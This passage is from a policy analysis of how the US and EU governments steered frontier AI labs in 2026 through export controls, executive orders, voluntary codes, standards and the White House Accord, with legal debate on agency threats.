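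Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the longer list damaged national security officials' trust in Anthropic. Officials had no clear power to demand a list, yet within weeks they objected to additions they had not approved.

### The executive order

Meanwhile the administration was working on a written procedure. In early May, Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, looked for a law that would let the president require labs to submit models for vetting. Dean Ball had advised the Trump White House on AI, and Kevin Frazier directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas. They found no secure basis in the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Communications Act of 1934. They thought labs would probably agree to two or three weeks of government testing anyway, because no lab wants headlines about cyberattacks by a model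 it chose not to have tested, and because a voluntary scheme might prevent a mandatory one.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning, reportedly worried that a voluntary review could become a de facto licensing regime. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, thought the cancellation was self-defeating because the order would have put a limited, voluntary process in writing. Without it, they warned, a White House under political pressure would have to improvise when the next serious threat came, which was "a recipe for overreach". They published this on 26 May, 17 days before the export controls.

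Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days of early access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. The signed order allows up to 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

The full text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models count as covered frontier models, meaning those with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public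 could wait much longer.

Under a disclaimer in section 3(c) of the order, carried over from the May draft, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The disclaimer limits only what officials can do under that section. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a lab could not sue to enforce the disclaimer.

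The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to participate. Ten days after the signing, labs had a strong new reason to participate.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government about the planned release several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak and reported it to Anthropic.

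On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking skills of every lab's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

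Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily, according to a Politico report summarised in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

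Shortly after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. It faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

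The two sides disagree about what came before the letter. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (reported in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). A source close to the company replied in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that officials had given Anthropic no details and that it never refused to fix the problem. Both accounts may be partly true. Anthropic did not withdraw the models by the deadline, but a fix within 90 minutes was hardly realistic. Many security experts think that no known method makes a model immune to jailbreaks. Anthropic knew something about the flaw, since Amazon had reported it and Anthropic argued to officials that other models could do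 the same things.

The formula helps explain why Anthropic held out. Officials wanted it to withdraw its models, and the main penalty for refusing was being forced to withdraw them. When S is not much larger than C, a firm should comply only if formal action is nearly certain or if it values goodwill highly. Anthropic had reasons to doubt that action would follow. The US government had never restricted the release of a frontier model, and nobody had objected before the launch.

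The legal basis was also weak. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers designed for other things. Export control experts quoted in the Miami Herald said that customers use these models remotely and that the export regulations do not control remote access.

Refusing probably hurt Anthropic more than a voluntary pause would have. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. The order also came at a bad time for Anthropic, which had filed to go public. The company chose to negotiate and sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend.

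On 26 June the administration let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies. The Commerce Department ended the export controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive*. The government got changes to Fable 5 as well as its temporary withdrawal. The model returned with stronger guardrails and passed more requests to weaker models.

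### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The White House next asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, though the company had planned to open it to everyone at launch. In *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, Gold cites a source who said both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. The executive order's voluntary framework did not exist yet, and Gold found confusion among AI companies about which part of the government was in charge. The Commerce Department, not the White House, had issued the earlier order to Anthropic.

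OpenAI agreed and launched a limited preview on 26 June with about 20 partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". In public he called the change "bad news". The wide release followed on 9 July.

OpenAI's position was quite different from Anthropic's two weeks earlier. A short preview would hurt it far less than losing the whole model to export controls, and it had just seen the government impose such controls within hours of a missed deadline. Both p and the gap between S and C were much larger than they had been for Anthropic. But OpenAI may have had reasons besides fear. If it really thought that its model could hack as well as Mythos, it had its own grounds for starting cautiously.

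The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also accuses the administration of pressuring other companies to join its programme, but does not name them.

### Keeping models from British testers

In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Politico published the story first and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior administration official said that the White House wanted to secure American systems before the labs shared models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

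Anthropic appears to have gone along with the request. When it released Mythos 5.1, it said the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the government to widen access. This makes the American request a more likely explanation for UK AISI's exclusion than Anthropic's unhappiness with the institute's cyber tests, though both may have contributed.

The official's claim about a long-standing policy is harder to check. UK AISI had received Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 before their releases in June and July, which fits the policy only if American testers had already finished with them. In November, UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, so the request evidently did not end UK AISI's early access to OpenAI's models. It may only have made the British testers test after the American ones.

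The labs gave up almost nothing by complying with this request. They lost no sales, and even a tiny chance of new export controls would have been reason enough to agree. Their compliance hurt UK AISI and anyone who relies on its findings, none of whom had a part in the decision.

### Wu's defence of threats, and the replies

American lawyers have argued for decades about whether agencies should govern by threat. Most legal scholars treat threats as a way to avoid proper procedure. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, defended them for fast-changing industries in *Agency Threats* (2011). He meant warning letters, speeches and private meetings in which an agency signals that it may act if firms do not change course.

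Wu thought that an agency facing a new technology has two poor alternatives to a threat. It can write a rule, which will probably rest on poorly understood facts, spend years in the courts and last a long time. Or it can do nothing and let firms set the industry's habits without public input. A threat is faster, and the agency can usually withdraw it if the facts turn out differently. Wu did not extend the argument to mature industries, and he considered threats presumptively abusive when an agency uses them to get around explicit limits set by Congress.

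One of his examples was a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told internet providers to respect four freedoms of internet users. The FCC later investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. In less than a month the company agreed to follow Powell's principles and paid $15,000, without admitting that it had done anything wrong or that the FCC had authority in the matter.

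Jerry Brito, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argued in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014) that the Madison River case counted against Wu, because courts later found that the FCC lacked the power to impose such rules. By then, the rest of the industry had already taken the case as a warning. Brito also denied that an agency must choose between making a rule, making a threat and doing nothing, since an agency that lacks facts can investigate, hold an inquiry or use the emergency procedures that the law provides for urgent rules.

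Brito's best argument is that officials who understand an industry too poorly to write a good rule for it also understand it too poorly to know what to demand in a threat. Wu replied that a firm can ignore a threat, so mistakes do little harm. But threats are only useful because firms don't ignore them, and a mistaken threat that firms obey does as much harm as a mistaken rule. Brito also doubted that officials reliably represent the public interest, and he feared that firms would struggle to plan if they could not predict what officials might demand.

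Brito's own case study is less convincing. It concerns a company that sold small, powerful magnets as a desk toy. He says threats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission drove the company out of business. But children had swallowed the magnets and suffered intestinal blockages, so the commission was responding to a real hazard.

Lars Noah, another law professor, was mainly concerned with remedies. Wu quotes him as calling threats an "intractable problem" because such wide discretion is so hard to control. Brito uses an example from Noah's work, the warning letters that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends to companies. These letters set a deadline for a company to change its behaviour, and the FDA has sometimes advised government buyers to avoid the company in the meantime. If the company sues, the FDA argues that the dispute is not ready for a court because the agency has not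 taken final action. The company can therefore suffer most of the harm of a penalty without getting the right to challenge one.

### How the theories fare against the events

AI in 2026 meets Wu's condition of high uncertainty about as well as any industry could. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and by June OpenAI had a model that it considered comparable. Officials who started writing an ordinary rule in April could hardly have finished it before either summer release. The government also withdrew the export controls after 18 days, which fits Wu's claim that officials can undo informal measures quickly. But the controls were a formal order, and even a partial exemption took two weeks of negotiation.

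The strongest evidence that early access helps comes from the work of defenders. A model that finds software flaws is useful to whoever gets it first, and a few weeks may be enough to patch the most serious ones. Yet Anthropic had begun Glasswing before the White House asked it to limit access, so the programme is better evidence for staged release than for pressure. The GPT-5.6 preview is a better test of pressure, because OpenAI had planned an open launch and changed it at the government's request. About 20 partners got access 13 days early. The best measure of what the request achieved would be how much they patched in that time, which the published descriptions of the preview do not establish.

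The June export controls hindered defenders in one respect, by taking Mythos 5 away from the trusted organisations that were using it to protect their systems. The first exemptions came two weeks later. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

The controls may also have rested on the kind of mistake Brito predicted. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask, which is what the model was for. Administration officials maintained that the jailbreak opened up dangerous capabilities. The government could have followed Brito's alternative of finding out first, and a few days of testing by its experts might have settled the matter. The Commerce Department already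 had a testing centre, CAISI, but it played only a small part.

But waiting was also risky, because if officials had been right about the danger, hundreds of millions of people could have used the model throughout testing. A temporary pause until the tests were done would have been a reasonable compromise, and the government's side maintains that it would have been enough.

Altman called the GPT-5.6 episode "a very productive process" on CNBC and said OpenAI and the government would learn from their first attempt, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. His praise is weak evidence that the process was a success, because he already had his release and would need the same officials' goodwill for the next model. When OpenAI agreed to the limited launch, he told staff he had made clear to the government that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

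### The charge of disguised licensing

Critics with very different politics have described these events as a form of licensing. Ball called the spring request to Anthropic "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the result "a licensing system in disguise", and the progressive Center for American Progress used almost the same words.

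They object to different things, though. Juan Londoño opposes AI licensing in general, but thinks an official licensing agency would at least have to give public reasons, stay within limits set by Congress and allow appeals. Labs dealing with the White House had none of these protections. Noah's complaint about warning letters is similar.

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but it is more worried about favouritism. In its hypothetical example, officials secretly decide before an election that one party's national committee is a trusted partner and the other's is not. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

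Ball is more sympathetic to the government than his remark about licensing suggests. In June he called the administration's concerns "100 percent legitimate" but said it was probably overreacting, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). He was about to join OpenAI at the time. He had himself proposed voluntary government testing with a fixed time limit.

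A licence is permission that a firm must have before it can act. By that definition, Anthropic was under a real licensing requirement for 18 days, at least for foreign users, because Lutnick's letter required government approval. OpenAI was not, because it could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 on the day it planned to. The White House insisted afterwards that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. But Altman's memo described officials approving individual customers, and an administration official had told Axios in June that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. The critics' description is fair for the few most capable models, but most AI products were never affected.

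Londoño goes too far in concluding that companies that do not submit to the government's tests will probably face retaliation. Officials restricted Anthropic's models because it did not withdraw one on demand, even though, by its own account, it had worked with government testers and told officials about the launch in advance. Restricting a lab that has cooperated is arguably worse for the government's own purposes, because a lab that expects trouble whether or not it cooperates has less reason to share a model early.

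Because the August framework is secret, it is harder for labs to know what they will gain by cooperating. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* had already described the administration's approach in June as a series of interventions in individual companies with few published standards. Wu's argument depends on threats being a temporary response to poorly understood facts. Officials could have used what they learned in June to publish a standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before they act. One source told Axios that such a standard might have prevented the export controls.

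Some labs would now prefer formal rules. Executives at frontier companies told Politico that the improvised approach was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed, according to The Next Web. They were also afraid to press the White House too hard for clarity, because it might respond with export controls or other retaliation.

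## How voluntary codes and standards become expected

Voluntary codes and technical standards are one alternative to improvised requests, and they do not need new legislation. They use the same words for every firm, and outsiders can usually read them. Firms may follow or ignore them, but over several years they can become almost as hard to ignore as a law.

A voluntary code tends to become expected in stages. Experts draft it, often at a government's invitation. Large firms sign it, partly because they helped write it and already do much of what it contains. The regulator treats signing as evidence of good faith and asks more questions of firms that have not signed. Then people who had no part in the drafting start to use the code. A buyer puts it in a contract, an insurer asks about it before quoting a price, a court consults it to decide whether a firm was careless, or a legislature writes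 it into a statute. Unless the code has become law, a firm that ignores it still breaks no rule, but it has to keep explaining why.

Some voluntary AI codes and standards have come closer to being expected than others. A regulator backs the EU's code for general-purpose models, and some American states have written a NIST framework into their laws. The White House Accord of September 2026 has signatures and a few deadlines.

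### The EU's Code of Practice

Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Act leaves out most of the detail on how to meet these requirements, and the Code of Practice supplies it.

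Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice from July 2024. According to the European Commission, more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rights holders and national governments took part, and the experts reviewed over 1,600 written submissions in three rounds. The experts published the Code on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission and a board of member states then confirmed that providers could use it to show compliance with the AI Act.

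The European Commission says the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. This is true, but the Commission also describes clear differences in how the AI Office treats companies that sign the Code and those that don't.

| | Firms that sign | Firms that do not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance | Follow the Code | Find other adequate means and report them to the AI Office |
| Focus of supervision | Whether the firm follows the Code | How the firm meets each duty in the Act |
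| Requests for information and model access | Fewer | Possibly more, throughout the model's life |
| Being late in the first year | Counts as good faith | No similar promise |
| Fines | Commitments may count in the firm's favour | No similar credit |

The AI Office can still find that a firm that signed and followed the Code broke the law. The Commission's guidelines rule out a "presumption of conformity with the AI Act" for signatories, as PYMNTS reported.

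The Commission expects a firm that hasn't signed the Code to explain why its own measures are good enough, and suggests a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. A firm that refuses to sign may therefore still end up using the Code as its benchmark.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code, complaining that it would hold back new products and that Europe had taken "the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). The EU AI Act still applies to Meta in full. Meta presumably judged that extra questions from the AI Office would be less of a burden than the Code's commitments.

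xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties, and it gets the benefits of signing only for safety. Firms can evidently choose where they want an easier relationship with the regulator.

Most of the other large developers signed the full code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list had 26 names in August 2025. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the biggest firms have stayed.

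### How the AI Office has used its powers

The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, as planned. The AI Office played down the date. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues (informal talks with providers) a "first tool of choice" and adds that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". The formal powers are for cases where these talks are not enough.

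Staffing is one likely reason for this preference. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect. A unit that size can't investigate every provider from scratch, and it has much less work to do if most of them follow one document.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One of the two groups that received them, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, was developers of some of the world's most advanced models, who were asked about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The Commission hasn't named these developers, but since most developers of such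 models have signed the Code, some of the recipients were almost certainly signatories, so signing evidently does not exempt a firm from formal questions.

The second group consisted of more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. The Act requires the summaries, so the AI Office had a good reason to write to these companies regardless of their absence from the dialogues. Still, the dialogues were optional, and companies that stayed away received a letter backed by potential fines. Some of them may have been too small to take part in ongoing talks with the AI Office.

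Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. He now understands the AI Office to expect that a provider has signed the Code or is "complying with its three chapters another way". Legally, a firm that has not signed must comply with the Act, and following the chapters is only one way to do so. When lawyers advise clients as Mätzler describes, the Code already serves as the benchmark.

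The AI Office also shapes what the Code means after firms have signed it. It chairs a taskforce of signatories, whose fourth meeting, in July 2026, discussed "marginal-risk" clauses. A lab includes such a clause in its safety policy so that it can proceed with a more capable model if a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe one. At the meeting, the AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

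Companies that signed the EU's voluntary GPAI Code of Practice in 2025 now have something close to an official commentary on one of its commitments, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis published in October, interprets that commitment the way EU lawyers interpret statutes. It examines the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, then the purpose. It also applies the EU principle of *effet utile*, which means preferring the interpretation that gives a provision practical effect. The analysis ends with a detailed checklist for dividing up four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that the arrangement works.

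The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's key concepts are also non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that disagrees with them has to be ready for a dispute.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the AI Act shortly before enforcement began. The amending law, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

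Under the original Act, the Commission could approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a type of binding EU measure, and give it general validity across the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed that power. The Commission now only has to assess whether a code is adequate and publish its assessment. The legislators reasoned that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Providers can still rely on an adequate code to show compliance.

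The Code lost a possible route to formal legal status six days before it gained a regulator with the power to fine. The second change probably matters more to a lab, because every firm has to think about who will receive the next information request, while few would have based their decision to sign on the remote chance of an implementing act.

The Commission has used the same approach for labelling AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations had signed a separate labelling code by the end of July. The Commission has more direct leverage here because the Omnibus preserved its power to write common rules itself if it finds the code inadequate. This gives the industry a reason to keep the voluntary code adequate.

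### European standards

A harmonised standard has a stronger legal effect than the Code. The Commission asks the European standards organisations for a standard, their committees draft it, and national standards bodies vote on it. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A product that meets the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

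A company may still ignore the standard and prove compliance in its own way, but this is slower and riskier, and may require an outside assessment. Under the Omnibus, makers of some regulated products containing high-risk AI can avoid that assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications, that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. The Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a case about building materials, that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it.

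This arrangement gives standards committees influence even when their standards are late, although they are private bodies that can't compel anyone. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in 2023 for AI standards by April 2025. The standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to supervise high-risk systems. The Omnibus cites both delays as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

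It matters who sits on the committees that write standards. National standards bodies send experts to the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC. These experts are mostly volunteers whose employers pay for their time, which favours large companies and consultancies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, found in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies.

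The count overstates corporate control in one way, because national bodies, not individual experts, cast the formal votes. But committees settle most of the wording by consensus long before a vote, and the people who attend every meeting have the most say. Companies also know how their systems work, so a committee without them would probably write worse standards. AI standards, however, deal with fundamental rights as well as engineering. An engineer from a software company may be the best person to specify a log file but has no special authority on how much discrimination a hiring system should be allowed to produce.

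### NIST's framework in state law

American states have used a simpler method, citing a federal document in their laws. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, however, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, offered a similar defence to companies that followed NIST's framework or the ISO standard on managing AI.

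A legal defence puts less pressure on companies than a legal duty does, but their lawyers will usually recommend qualifying for it. If following the framework costs little and could defeat a lawsuit, a company has no good reason to choose an unrecognised one.

The Texas defence refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile, so when NIST revises the profile, the defence changes without a vote in Texas. This keeps the law up to date and saves legislators from writing technical rules, but gives whoever controls NIST some influence over state law. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, for example, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

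### From voluntary testing to a condition of sale

The federal government can use its purchasing to give companies a reason to join a voluntary scheme. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on frontier models, disclaims any mandatory licence, but the leading labs already sell to the government and want to sell more. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Jessica Tillipman (2026) sets out three ways that participation in the order's testing scheme could become a condition of selling to the government.

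Congress could act first, as it did for disability access with Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy technology that disabled people can use. Companies found it cheaper to build one accessible product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions. Other large buyers began to ask for the same paperwork, so the federal purchasing rule also changed products sold to other customers.

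The president could also act without Congress by issuing an executive order, which would lead to a memo from the White House budget office and then to new contract terms. This has already happened in another area of AI policy. After an executive order against "woke AI", the Department of Energy told its contracting officers to insert a clause on "unbiased AI" in relevant contracts. The clause binds subcontractors at every level, and violating it can lead to termination.

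Individual contracts are the least visible way for a voluntary standard to become expected. An agency can give bidders a better score if their models have been through government testing, or a large contractor can demand such testing of its own suppliers. Tillipman distinguishes a floor, which a bidder must meet to be eligible, from a discriminator, which only improves the bidder's chances. A discriminator can be more powerful at first because firms change their behaviour before anyone has announced a requirement. It can also become a floor in a later contract.

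FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking the security of cloud services, shows how the second route works over time. It began in 2011 as guidance from the White House budget office on how agencies should approve cloud services. The aim was to check each service once against a common baseline so that agencies would not have to repeat the analysis. Agencies liked this because most of them lacked the expertise to do the checks well, and none wanted to be responsible for choosing a service that was later hacked. FedRAMP approval soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government, years before Congress put the programme into law in 2022.

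This kind of dependence seems even more likely with frontier models, because very few agencies could test a model's hacking ability themselves. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to support AI evaluations for USAi, a central platform on which federal agencies test and adopt AI. Agencies will probably prefer to cite a central evaluation when one is available, even if no one tells them to.

The comparison with FedRAMP is imperfect because FedRAMP approval means a service has met a security baseline, while Tillipman calls the "covered frontier model" designation a risk label, not a seal of approval. A buyer could easily confuse the two. FedRAMP also developed around a public baseline, whereas the NSA's benchmark is classified. A company that loses a contract could challenge the contract's visible terms but perhaps not the test behind them. Tillipman would keep the threat details secret, publish the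 general method, and put CAISI in charge of the public standard.

Defence contractors have pushed back, narrowing the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification scheme and slowing it down for years, though they rarely stopped selling to the Pentagon. Tillipman was also making a forecast in June 2026. It is plausible, but the fact that the government could take this route does not show that it has.

### The White House Accord

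On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the four layers of control the companies promised. The companies will monitor their models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor will assess it, and an independent committee of the board will receive reports from both.

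Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing". The Accord contains no immediate commitment to legislation, only a statement that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

Officials met the companies again on 3 December and agreed dates, according to a White House statement that CNA (2026) reported. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

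Oddly, the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they must have the standards that an auditor would check, so the early audits may test whether a company follows rules it has only just written for itself. The auditors' independence is a separate problem.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the December meeting. Meta came even though it had refused the EU's Code. The Accord is much shorter than the Code, and no regulator is ready to question the companies about it. Refusing a White House invitation would also have been awkward so soon after the export controls on Anthropic.

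The Accord could still gain force in several ways. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive business practices, and a dated public promise is easier to test than a vague one. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials leading the administration's new AI task force. Illinois already requires safety audits, and California has passed laws to validate AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, shares many elements with the Accord. If it passes, the companies will already have practised meeting similar requirements. They could also use the Accord to argue that the bill is unnecessary. Tillipman made this point about the June order, calling agreement to a voluntary regime the best argument against a mandatory one.

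The signatories have also agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards". Competitors who set standards together can face antitrust claims, and Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. The companies' lawyers may therefore want the standards to stay general.

### Speed, expertise and the missing legislature

Defenders of voluntary texts usually argue that experts can write them quickly, get the technical detail right and revise them when they turn out to be wrong. In the EU, the claim about speed held only for the Code, which took a year. Work on the harmonised standards began more than a year before work on the Code, but they still missed their deadline. Both relied on outside experts, so expertise alone doesn't explain the difference. The Code's drafting had a small group in charge and a firm end date, while standards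 committees have to build consensus among national delegations.

The Code's technical quality is harder to judge, but the process at least exposed it to a lot of criticism before publication. A parliament would struggle to decide, and probably would not want to decide, how a lab should divide responsibility for risk among its managers.

The defence is weakest when the Code is revised. The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years, which is a long time in a field where OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about five months. The Commission will also invite signatories to sign each updated version, so a firm can decline a stricter one. The drafters of a revision will have to consider how many refusals from large firms they can accept.

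Critics object that such rules bypass the legislature and favor the firms that help write them. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* makes this case against the June executive order, which has the government design a voluntary framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. The article predicts that a few companies and their allies in the administration will write the rules to suit themselves. Leading firms help decide who gets early access to the best models, and smaller ones struggle to catch up.

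The objection is much stronger against the Accord than against the Code. Elected legislators set the duties that the Code explains, and in 2026 they limited the Code's legal effect. Civil society groups and academics helped draft it. Its most demanding chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, so it is hard to call that chapter a barrier that large firms built against small ones. The Accord is not based on a statute, and its signatories plan to write the standards themselves.

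Even in Europe, though, the process was most open at the start. More than 1,400 people could comment on the Code while the experts were drafting it. The AI Office can now adjust what the Code means far more quickly through the taskforce and private dialogues with providers, where civil society has no comparable role.

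## How expert bodies put pressure on governments

Governments also come under informal pressure, sometimes from institutes they set up themselves. UK AISI and CAISI can tell their governments what a model can do, but can't make them act on it. Some sceptics claim that expert advice moves governments mainly when the adviser controls something they need, such as money, or when markets act on the adviser's verdict. International finance offers better tests of this claim than the AI institutes, which are only about three years old. Central bankers, anti-money-laundering experts and World Bank economists have pressed governments on financial matters, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

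An expert body can brief ministers in confidence. Its staff can then be frank and draw on secret intelligence, but a minister who dislikes the advice can ignore it without the public knowing. Publishing makes it politically harder to do nothing. Once a public body has reported that a model can break into company networks, MPs and journalists will ask what the government did about it, and they will ask again if an attack follows.

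Expert bodies can also put pressure on governments less visibly, by sharing staff with them. Someone who works for both an institute and the prime minister can pass on a finding the day it arrives and tell the institute which questions ministers care about. This could lead the institute to avoid findings that ministers would dislike.

An expert body can put pressure on governments by scoring countries against a common standard. If banks, investors or aid agencies then treat the low scorers worse, the ranking can work even if no minister reads it and the experts threaten nobody.

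### What Britain did after the Mythos tests

UK AISI published its evaluation of Mythos within a week of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026, according to CEPA. The model took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, a task that UK AISI thought would take human experts about 20 hours. No earlier model had done this. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* also lists the test's limits, including the absence of active defenders and of any penalty for setting off alarms.

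The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government had "taken action based on our findings" (City AM, *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*). The most visible action was an open letter to business leaders on 15 April, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), from Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, then security minister. They cited the Mythos test and asked every company to discuss cyber risk at board level, get a basic security certificate called Cyber Essentials and sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). They proposed no new duty and described the steps as the same ones the government recommended against ordinary attacks.

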